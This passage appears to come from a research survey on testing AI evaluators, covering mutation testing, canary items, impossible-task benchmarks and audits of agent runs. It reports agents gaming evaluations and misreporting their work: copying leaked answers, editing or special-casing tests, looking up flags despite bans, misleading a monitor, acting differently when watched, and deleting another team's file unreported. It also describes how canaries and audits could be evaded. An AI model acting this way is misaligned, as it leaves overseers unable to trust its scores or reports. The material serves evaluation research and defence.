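Gozel then made the larger judge write and commit to its own solution before seeing any candidates. This eliminated the false passes on the interval task but increased them on another task, where the judge's own solution was wrong. Asking a judge to do the task is therefore an easy way to find out whether it is likely to notice damage. However, only two of Gozel's four tasks could show any effect.

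### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

These experiments help predict real performance only if evaluators that catch planted defects also catch natural ones. Mutation testing relies on an assumption called the coupling effect, which holds that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will probably also detect complex ones.

*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reports that the first study to compare mutants with real faults found that they caused similar errors and failures. In 2014, René Just and colleagues asked whether mutants are a valid substitute for real faults, and found that tests' ability to detect mutants was closely related to their ability to detect real faults. Defects that people plant by hand may be less representative. One comparison reviewed in the 2018 paper found that they can make a test suite look worse than it is, presumably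 because people tend to choose defects that are hard to detect.

Later work weakened the case. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study by Papadakis and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection once they controlled for the number of tests. A larger test suite tends to catch more defects of every kind, so mutation scores and real fault detection rise together even if mutants are otherwise unlike real faults.

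A surviving mutant is more reliable evidence about an evaluator than a high mutation score. If the evaluator approves a mutant that is truly defective, it has a gap, even if that defect is rare. But a score of 95% does not mean that the evaluator will catch 95% of natural defects.

There is less evidence for AI systems. *Time to REFLECT* examined ordinary agent runs to check that the failures it planted also occur naturally. This supports its list of failure types, but does not show that the planted examples are as easy or hard to spot as natural ones. Bodhwani and colleagues' crippled agents illustrate the risk, since most of them failed because they were cut off, which seldom happens to ordinary agents. The same doubt applies to experiments that send human reviewers manuscripts with planted errors.

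Detection rates also depend on who writes the damage. When Hassell and colleagues switched editing models but kept the same list of edits, detection rates changed by an average of 7.5 points, while responses to harmless edits changed by only 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's detection rate on mathematics rose from 48.6% to 67.6%. A detection rate therefore describes a judge's performance on a particular set of defects, and two published rates are hard to compare if different models or people wrote the defects.

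People who plant defects are also limited to the ones they can think of. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, measured how much this can leave out. Hill had written a verifier that checks whether published results match the files behind them. An outside engineer replaced one of those files with the four characters "null" and changed a reported count from 3 to 9999. With nothing to compare, the verifier found no mismatch and passed the forgery.

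After fixing that fault, Hill used mutation testing on the verifier itself, deleting one at a time the 112 statements that reject bad submissions. The tests and examples together failed to detect 75 of the deletions. The examples included 16 tampered submissions that Hill had made to prove that the verifier could reject bad work. Those 16 submissions alone detected only 10 of the deletions, and could have detected at most 16.

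Fixing individual faults barely improved test coverage. Hill found four more forgeries by hand, and after the repairs the tests covered 39 of 119 rejection statements, up from 37 of 112. Writing a test for each uncovered statement raised this to 112 of 119, but that improvement was partly guaranteed because Hill wrote the tests to cover the statements being counted. The evidence also comes from one person's work on one verifier.

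Deleting each statement in turn makes a test depend less on its author's imagination, but it covers only the checks that exist. One of Hill's four forgeries succeeded because the verifier had no check for it, so there was no statement to delete.

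## Canary items: test cases that no honest candidate can pass

Testing an evaluator on damaged work shows whether it can reject wrong answers, but not whether a candidate copied the answer key, because even a flawless evaluator will approve correct answers that were copied. One way to catch copying is to plant a case whose official answer nobody would reach by doing the task. Testers call such a case a canary, but they also use the word for two other devices, and a triggered canary means something different for each.

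### Three devices called canaries

The name comes from computer security, where a canary token is a credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it reveals an intruder.

| Device | What sets off the alarm | What the alarm establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpassable case | A candidate passes it | Something is wrong with the run, the case or the evaluator | Whether the cause is a leaked answer, another cheat, a badly written case or a scoring bug |
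| Known-bad item among real work | The evaluator approves it | The evaluator has made a false pass | How often it does so, and why |
| Marker string in a dataset | A model reproduces it | The model's training data contained the string | Whether the model also learned the answers |

The known-bad item is like a mutant, except that testers slip it into the ordinary flow of work. One approval is weak evidence that the judge has failed. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of having broken down and approving everything, and a working judge rejects 75% of bad items. One approval raises the probability of a breakdown from 5% to only 17%, because a working judge also approves one bad item in four. Three approvals in a row, on items with unrelated defects, raise it to 77%.

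The best-known marker string belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), every task includes a unique random identifier so that testers can check whether a model trained on the benchmark. Developers can also use the string to filter the tasks out of their training data. A model has practically no chance of guessing the string, so if a model reproduces it, that is strong evidence that the string was in the training data.

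A model's ability to recite a canary string is much weaker evidence that it knows the answers than that it saw the string in training. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chatbot training, could recite the string but recalled large portions of code for only some of the 19 tasks tested. The string has also spread to other benchmarks and to blog posts, as *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* describes, so a model may have learned it there. A model that can't recite the string may still have trained on the questions, since a filter might delete the string and leave the questions in place.

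Researchers also plant invented secrets, called canaries, in training data to measure how easily outsiders can extract private information from a model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that adding more canaries can greatly increase memorisation. A model with many planted secrets may therefore leak more than an ordinary model.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend hiding random values in parts of the test environment where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one of these values appears in an agent's output, the agent has looked where it should not have, and testers should not trust its score. False alarms are few because the values are so hard to guess. But an agent can read off-limits files and escape detection by copying only the answers it needs.

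### The full stop that exposed a leak

Wahi discovered by accident the value of a case that no honest candidate can pass. One of the 47 cases in a suite for testing contract reviewers had a malformed reference answer, which required the agent to flag a single full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No honest review would do that, yet some early runs scored 47 out of 47.

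The agents in those runs could open files, and their workspace still contained results from earlier evaluations. In the log that Wahi reconstructs, the agent found the task ambiguous, listed the files in its directory, opened an old results file and copied the expected answer for the current case. Its recorded reasoning included the sentence "We will output this exact string."

Wahi then deleted the stored results, removed the file tools and ran the suite again. The score fell to 68.1%, or 32 of 47. Across this suite and five others, every score was 100% when the answers were accessible, and scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9% when they were not.

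The 31.9-point drop on the contract suite may not be due to cheating alone, because the clean runs removed the agents' tools as well as the answers. In one tool-free baseline, agents kept trying to open a file they could no longer reach, and four cases timed out. Agents may also find a leaked answer that they could have worked out themselves. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. A canary can therefore reveal a leak, but measuring how much the leak raised the score requires a clean rerun.

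An honest agent can sometimes get a perfect score. Wahi's smallest suite had nine cases, and the agent passed eight of them without the leak. An agent with an 8-in-9 chance on each case would pass all nine about a third of the time. If the suite includes a case that no honest agent can pass, a tester can tell that a perfect score is wrong without knowing how good the agent is.

Wahi turned the accident into a deliberate method by planting in each suite one case that no honest candidate can pass. A score of 100% triggers an automatic audit for leaks, and nobody trusts the result or adopts the new version until the audit is finished. The method does not depend on how the answers got out, so it would work equally well if the agent had found them through a search engine or tampered with the scoring program so that every case passed.

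It would be safer, however, to raise the alarm whenever a candidate passes the canary, whatever its total score. Under the current trigger, an agent that copied 46 answers, including the one about the full stop, and got the last case wrong would score 97.9% and avoid the audit. There is little evidence so far that planted canaries catch leaks in practice. Wahi's list of 13 rejections by automatic checks includes only one canary alarm, which appears to be the original accident.

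### Benchmarks made of impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built whole benchmarks of canary items by taking programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. The agent can see the tests, so it needs no leaked answer key to cheat. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to return "false" for 7. A correct function fails this test, but an agent can pass it by adding a special case for 7.

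Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two altered versions of each task. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the function must return two different results for the same input. Under the instructions, the agent must follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed, so an honest agent should score zero.

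GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 all passed about half. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the instructions. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true, or counting calls to a function so that it could return a different answer on the second.

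Small changes to the set-up had large effects on GPT-5.

| Conflicting tasks from | Change | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Loose instructions replaced by strict ones | 92% to 1% |
| SWE-bench | Looser instructions replaced by strict ones | 66% to 54% |
| SWE-bench | Agent may also stop and ask for a human | 54% to 9% |

The same strict instructions left o3's rate on the LiveCodeBench tasks at 33%. The option to stop affected Claude Opus 4.1 much less than GPT-5.

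Passing a wrong test counts as cheating only if the instructions clearly rank the specification above the tests. The loosest version of the instructions said to pass all the tests, so an agent that bent its code to fit a wrong test was arguably obeying them. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions asked only for code that follows the specification.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance and blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main method of cheating, though agents could still write code to fit particular tests. Averaged over all the models, feedback and repeated attempts raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

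### Newer models and solvable tasks

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, at very different rates. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three recent Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks, which contain one wrong test, compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 60 for Haiku 5.5. None of them passed a conflicting task, because every cheat was a special case in the code, and a special case can't satisfy two tests that contradict each other.

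Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating here too. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times under the ordinary instructions. It cheated 8 times when warned that an AI would review the transcript, 6 times when warned that a person would review the work, and 6 times when the only addition was "This session is recorded." An instruction not to special-case tests reduced the number to 1. Performance on the solvable versions did not measurably change.

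Anthropic tests models on its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

Training can quickly raise a model's cheating rate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded exploits. Its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Teaching the model beforehand to follow a written code of conduct, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, did not prevent the increase.

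These rates do not predict how often a model cheats when it could succeed honestly. Other benchmarks test this with tasks that can be solved either honestly or by a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which uses machine-learning tasks, seven models took the shortcut in 20.8% to 76.1% of runs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The rates depend so much on the tasks that a model's cheating rate means little without the name of the test. These benchmarks also lack the main advantage of canary items, because a pass could be honest and somebody has to judge each run.

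Passes on impossible tasks are useful for testing judges because every pass is known to be a cheat. Zhong and colleagues gave such transcripts to LLM monitors, which caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 misled the monitor in one case by claiming that its code preserved "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop using the old option names. In Ghosh's study, a newer judge caught all 55 cheats, but those were all plain special cases in short programs.

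### How much one pass proves

Suppose 5% of evaluation runs have a leak, and a candidate passes the canary in 90% of runs with a leak and 1% of runs without one. Of 2,000 runs, 100 will have a leak, and the candidate will pass in 90 of them. It will also pass in 19 of the 1,900 clean runs. Since 90 of the 109 passes come from runs with a leak, one pass raises the probability of a leak from 5% to about 83%.

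The result depends heavily on the 1% pass rate for clean runs. If the 90% were only 60%, one pass would still raise the probability to 76%. But if clean runs passed 5% of the time, the probability after one pass would be less than half.

| Chance of a pass without a leak | Probability of a leak after one pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 8.8% | 35% |
| 25% | 16% |

The last two rows are realistic for carelessly written canaries. Zhong and colleagues found that 8.8% of their one-off SWE-bench tasks could be passed with either the official fix or no change at all, and removed them. A candidate who guesses on a four-option multiple-choice canary will pass 25% of the time.

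On the same assumptions, if a candidate fails the canary, the probability of a leak falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The 90% matters more here, because if candidates with access to the answers use them on the canary only half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 2.6%.

If the canaries are independent, a second pass raises the probability of a leak from 83% to 99.8%. Suppose instead that the same person wrote both and misread the same rule, so that an honest candidate who passes one always passes the other. The second pass then adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 83%. Even if the shared mistake explains only half of the honest passes, the second pass raises the probability only to about 90%. Canaries should therefore come from different authors and be impossible for different reasons.

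A scoring bug can also let a candidate pass every canary without cheating, because an evaluator that approves everything will approve the canaries too. The passes are still a useful alarm, but a tester who assumes the candidate cheated will misidentify the cause. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi's later paper, therefore treats a pass as an alarm, not as proof of cheating.

When a candidate passes a canary, a tester can narrow down the cause by submitting an empty answer and an ordinary wrong answer to the same item. If the evaluator approves either, it is broken. If it rejects both, an expert can check whether the official answer is unreachable, and the tester can search the log for where the candidate found it.

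Asking the candidate whether it cheated is worthwhile because a confession is useful evidence, but it is not enough because a denial cannot be relied on. In Ghosh's study, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 final reports, although Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had never mentioned it without being asked. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in its own experiments that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that when they did describe what they had done, they often presented it as allowed.

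### Building a good canary

A canary should look like every other case, and its answer should be specific enough that nobody reaches it by luck. These aims conflict, because an honest candidate is very unlikely to give an absurd answer, such as a single full stop, but a candidate reading the answer key may notice that it is odd. A plausible answer is harder to notice, but an honest candidate may give it by mistake.

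A small error that a candidate is unlikely to make by accident is a good compromise. Suppose a task asks for the total of three charges of 1,250, 980 and 2,080, and the key gives 4,370 instead of the correct 4,310. A candidate who copies the key will probably answer 4,370, whereas an honest one has little reason to. A wrong total of 3,330 would be a poor choice because anyone who overlooked the second charge would get it.

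The false answer has to be stored with the real ones and in the same format, or a leak of the real answers will not include it. The list of canaries should be kept separately, where neither the candidate nor any program that tries to improve the candidate can access it. If each copy of the answer key has a different false answer, the false answer that turns up will also identify the copy that leaked.

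Testers should leave canaries out of the main score. In a suite of nine ordinary cases and one canary, a flawless honest candidate would score 90% and a cheat 100%, so an optimiser that kept whatever scored highest would select the cheat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends reporting canary results separately for a similar reason. Once they are separate, a perfect main score is no longer evidence of cheating, so testers have to rely on the canary alone to detect it.

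A person should check every canary before use, and both a correct solution and an empty one should fail it. Zhong and colleagues tested for these failures automatically on the SWE-bench tasks but could not on LiveCodeBench, because it lacks standard solutions. Ordinary cases also need checking, because a mistake can make one impossible to pass. Ghosh found a control task that was meant to be solvable, but its visible test contradicted its description, making it an accidental canary like Wahi's.

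Canaries also need replacing, because each use could leak the answer. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a developer who evaluates 100 clean versions should expect one false alarm, so the audit has to be easy enough to repeat.

### How a candidate can escape

A candidate with the answer key could use it on the real cases and fail the canary on purpose. Wahi acknowledges this weakness but has not seen a candidate exploit it. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because successful evasion would look just like honest work. Evasion is harder if the canary's wrong answer is close to the right one, because the candidate has to work out the right answer to notice that the key is wrong. On tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, a capable candidate could still check every answer before copying it.

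To fail a canary on purpose, a candidate has to suspect that the item is a test, and models sometimes recognise evaluations. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), one coding model reasoned about how benchmarks copy a project at an early stage, and suspected that the official fix was still among the stored files. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model became suspicious of a BrowseComp question's unusual structure, worked out which benchmark it came from and obtained the answer key.

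In both cases, the model responded to the suspected test by looking for the answers. A canary is well suited to catching this, provided the model relies on the answer key it finds. It is also easier to recognise an evaluation than to identify the canary within it.

Ghosh found that only 1 of 570 transcripts from ordinary runs contained a remark that the task looked like a test. This is weak evidence of how often the models noticed, because the transcripts left out their private reasoning and two of the three models mostly wrote no visible text. However, Sonnet 5.5 cheated much less when told "This session is recorded," which gave it reason to think someone might check. A low cheating rate in an obvious test may therefore not carry over to work that nobody seems to be watching.

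Because ImpossibleBench is public, a developer could train a model to report contradictory tests, and its cheating rate would fall even if it still cheated in other ways. Khursheed and colleagues found that good behaviour on one test of this kind need not extend to another. Training models in a code of conduct reduced their cheating on short written tasks with an obvious loophole, but when tested before any training on exploits, these models cheated on the impossible SWE-bench tasks about as often as the original model.

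## Audits of real evaluation runs

An auditor checks whether agents earned their passes in past evaluation runs, without adding artificial elements such as mutants, empty submissions or canaries. An AI agent's run usually leaves a transcript, or trace, of every message, command and result. Developers often also keep the files the agent produced and the code that graded them. An auditor can read the transcript to see how the agent reached its answer, rerun the grader on the saved files, and compare the number of passes with the number the agent earned.

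### Four questions about a recorded pass

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) splits an audit into four questions. It audits five models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded mostly by scripts, and five on Terminal-Bench. The table shows how many recorded passes failed each check; some failed more than one.

| Question | How the audit answers it | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
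|---|---|---|---|
| Does the benchmark's own grader confirm the pass? | Rerun it on the saved output | 34 | 24 |
| Did the agent work out the answer? | Trace each value to its origin | 31 | 19 |
| Was the agent's final report true? | Compare it with the rerun result | 7 | 12 |
| Is the result stable? | Run the task five times | 20 | 68 |
| **Passed all four checks** | | **19 (22.6%)** | **76 (42.2%)** |

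The audit traces an answer by using the reference solution to identify the values that earned credit, then searching the transcript for them. A value that appears in a command's output counts as computed. The audit also looks for values that came from an input file or the prompt, that the agent typed by hand, or that have no visible source. An LLM judge examines the doubtful cases and considers whether the task required a calculation. It votes three times, and a finding against the agent requires at least two votes.

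In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for annotating genetic variants. The grader confirmed the score, and the agent's report was accurate. But the agent had copied a value from the prompt instead of computing the answer as it was supposed to. Sediqin and colleagues ran the task five more times, and the agent passed three times. By contrast, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 priced a set of financial options, the audit traced all 60 values to real computations or inputs, and all five repeats got full marks.

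The 22.6% figure does not mean that the other passes were fraudulent. Of the 34 passes that the grader did not confirm, 10 were on tasks whose grader could not run offline, and another 23 failed on the rerun. The grader gave consistent verdicts when it ran repeatedly on the same files, so chance is unlikely to explain those failures. The original grading may have been wrong, or the audit may have been wrong because the saved files or the software environment differed from the original.

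Of the 84 passes, 22 (26%) contained answers that the agent apparently never worked out, which is the clearest evidence of unearned credit. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 10 of these 22, out of its 18 passes, and Claude Opus 5 produced one, out of its 20. In the other nine runs that failed this check, the audit could not reach a verdict.

Instability is a different kind of problem, because an unstable pass may still be correct. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed in all five runs only 59% of the time, so this check would reject about 41% of the tasks it can usually do. That is reasonable if the evaluation is meant to show that the agent is dependable. The check is also noisy, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unstable results on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of runs and on 46% of 50 of the same tasks in another.

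### Cheating on security challenges

Cybench is a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string called the flag. The challenges come from past competitions, so solutions are online. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 of these challenges with internet access. Each model worked under three sets of instructions: one that did not mention cheating, one that told it not to look up the flag or the solution, and one that listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

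The researchers audited all 1,518 transcripts in four steps. An LLM judge read each transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious commands and search terms. The judge then reconsidered the cases where it had missed something the program found, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The solve rate in the table counts only passes without any sign of cheating.

| Instructions | Pass rate | Solve rate | Passes with cheating | Runs with attempted cheating |
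|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 33.0% |
| Ordinary ban | 42.2% | 36.0% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 18.6% |
| Strict ban | 36.6% | 34.4% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 8.5% |

Without a ban, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and the pass rate was 41.5% while the solve rate was only 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to cheating and conclude that some scores were up to five times too high. GPT-5.4 had the most inflated score, passing 10 challenges but only 2 without cheating.

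That conclusion goes too far if the aim is to measure what the models can do. Under the ordinary ban, GPT-5.4 solved 9 challenges honestly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 honest solutions to 20. A model that looks up an answer may still be able to find it alone, so the solve rate without a ban probably understates ability while the pass rate overstates it. The solve rates of 34% to 36% under the two bans are probably better estimates. Each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four challenges.

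NIST defines cheating in evaluations by the evaluator's intent, so a model that searches the web can count as cheating even if nobody told it not to. This definition suits an audit of scores, because a flag copied from the web is not evidence of hacking skill, even if the model did nothing wrong. It is less suitable for judging a model's honesty.

The bans worked much better against web searches than against other methods. The number of runs with a suspicious web search fell from 161 under the first set of instructions to 25 under the strict ban. The number in which the agent looked for the flag in the evaluation's own files or systems rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs under the strict ban, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

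### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. NIST's center used an AI tool that NIST built to search old transcripts, and found cheating in about 0.3% of its logs. A 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

The different denominators explain only a little of the gap. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failures. Measured the same way, the 78 cheated passes in the Dreadnode study would be 15.4% of the runs without a ban, still about 50 times NIST's rate. Failed attempts to cheat cannot explain the gap with the 3.4% figure either, because both studies' rates are shares of successful runs.

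The audits also defined cheating differently. Stein and colleagues looked for runs where the agent had found a published solution or overwritten the tests. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the challenge or its competition, even if the agent found nothing useful. The agent may therefore have solved the challenge honestly in some of the 78 passes they counted as cheated.

Instructions and internet access probably mattered more. With the strict ban, the Dreadnode audit found cheating in 5.9% of passes, which is statistically indistinguishable from 3.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may discourage cheating by default. Almost all the cheating they found without a ban involved the web, so removing internet access would have prevented most of it.

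Results for a single model support this explanation. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 56.5% of the Dreadnode runs without a ban, 30.4% with the ordinary ban and 8.7% with the strict one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which have explicit rules. The rate therefore cannot be a fixed property of the model.

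Other differences are harder to assess. The Dreadnode study included newer models, and its auditors had a program and a human reviewer to catch what the LLM judge missed. Auditing one set of transcripts with all three methods would show how much of the gap comes from the auditors and how much from the runs.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, often rejected good bug fixes because its tests were too specific or its task descriptions too vague. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented this subset as a more reliable test, and it soon became the standard measure of progress in AI coding.

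In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4%).

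| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the description does not mention | 35.5% | Tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% was close to the limit. Any further progress might have come from models guessing or remembering what the tests required.

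OpenAI found signs of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. These tasks had in effect become canary items. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested more widely for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions, and in one case Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

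The audit is poor evidence of how often the tests accept wrong work, because OpenAI selected problems that a model had failed. That selection is good for finding tests that reject correct fixes, but it would tend to leave out tests that accept everything, since those make a problem look solved. An auditor has to examine solutions that passed to find those tests.

In METR's review, project maintainers said they would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. That is an upper limit on the share of broken fixes, since some rejections were only about style. But a developer who takes an 80% score to mean that an agent can fix 80% of bugs without further human work is probably far too optimistic.

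OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark. The best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents under human supervision then reviewed the flagged tasks, and software engineers reviewed them separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that could let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. AI reviewers may therefore be worse at noticing missing checks than overly strict ones.

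An agent can pass even sound tests by finding the answer instead of working it out. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewer judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes. Kouremetis and colleagues report that another company, Datacurve, flagged 18 to 25% of passes by Claude Opus models on the same benchmark, but Datacurve counted only fixes that the agent had found in the project's own history.

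OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual SWE-bench Verified problems, so outsiders cannot check them or recalculate scores without the flawed problems. This is a better reason for caution than OpenAI's possible motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to discredit the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own model, and the company later withdrew its support for the replacement.

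### Different models, different tests

METR's 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* was one of the first to measure how often leading models cheat in ordinary evaluations. The models cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general set of tasks but in over 30% of runs on its research engineering tasks. Rates varied at least as widely a year later. MIRI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, another METR benchmark.

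The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models on the same tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the tracker's reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal's article and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

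| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences near the top mean less, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

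Gray Swan's definition is broader than most because it includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, whether or not this fooled a scoring system. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This matters to anyone deploying the agent, but it is not the same as falsely passing a test.

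Some results agree across benchmarks. In Sediqin and colleagues' audit of Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 had not worked out its answer on 6.2% of tasks and Grok 4.7 had not on 43.3%, close to Gray Swan's figures for the same models. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 had not worked out its answer on 13.4% of tasks in the audit, whereas in Ghosh's study it cheated on 43% of the coding tasks that had one wrong test.

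The same audit can give very different results for one model on two benchmarks. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had not worked out the answer in 10 of its 18 passes on Agents' Last Exam, but it found no such case in 19 passes on Terminal-Bench. Sediqin and colleagues point out that many Terminal-Bench tasks ask for code, so there are few answers to copy, and that their method cannot detect code written only to satisfy the tests. The low rate may therefore be due more to the tasks and the audit than to the model.

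*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. One explanation is that cheating gains a model little when it can succeed honestly. To learn how often an agent will cheat at a particular job, a developer therefore needs to audit runs of that job, including the hard cases.

### Errors in the audit

An auditor is also an evaluator, often an LLM judge, and can make the same kinds of mistakes as the evaluator it checks. The judge in the Dreadnode study did well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The pattern-matching program caught some of the signs the judge missed, such as a search for the flag 200 steps into a run. But a cheat that neither the judge nor the program detected would usually have counted as an honest solution.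 Kouremetis and colleagues did not publish error rates for the complete procedure.

An audit can also mistake legitimate work for cheating. In a security challenge, running a command to read the flag is cheating if the agent does it on its own machine, but it is often the correct last step on the target. A program that searches only for the command can wrongly count the second case as cheating.

Sediqin and colleagues checked by hand all 63 passes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam that their audit had flagged as unearned, and every flag was correct. To find out what the audit missed, they inserted the correct answer into runs that had passed the check. The audit caught 36 of 38 insertions that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which a program had written the answer. An agent could therefore evade the audit by putting a made-up value into a script and running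 it, so the true number of unearned passes may be higher than the audit found.

Such tests are the best evidence that an audit works, and they are easier to run when someone knows in advance which transcripts contain a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared LLM judges with human review and found the judges highly effective in clear cases of cheating on programming tasks. Unclear cases are harder and may be more common in long runs.

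Some cheating leaves no trace in the transcript. An agent that remembers a bug fix from its training can write it down without searching, and the transcript may look the same as if it had worked out the fix. OpenAI had to question models directly to find this kind of contamination.

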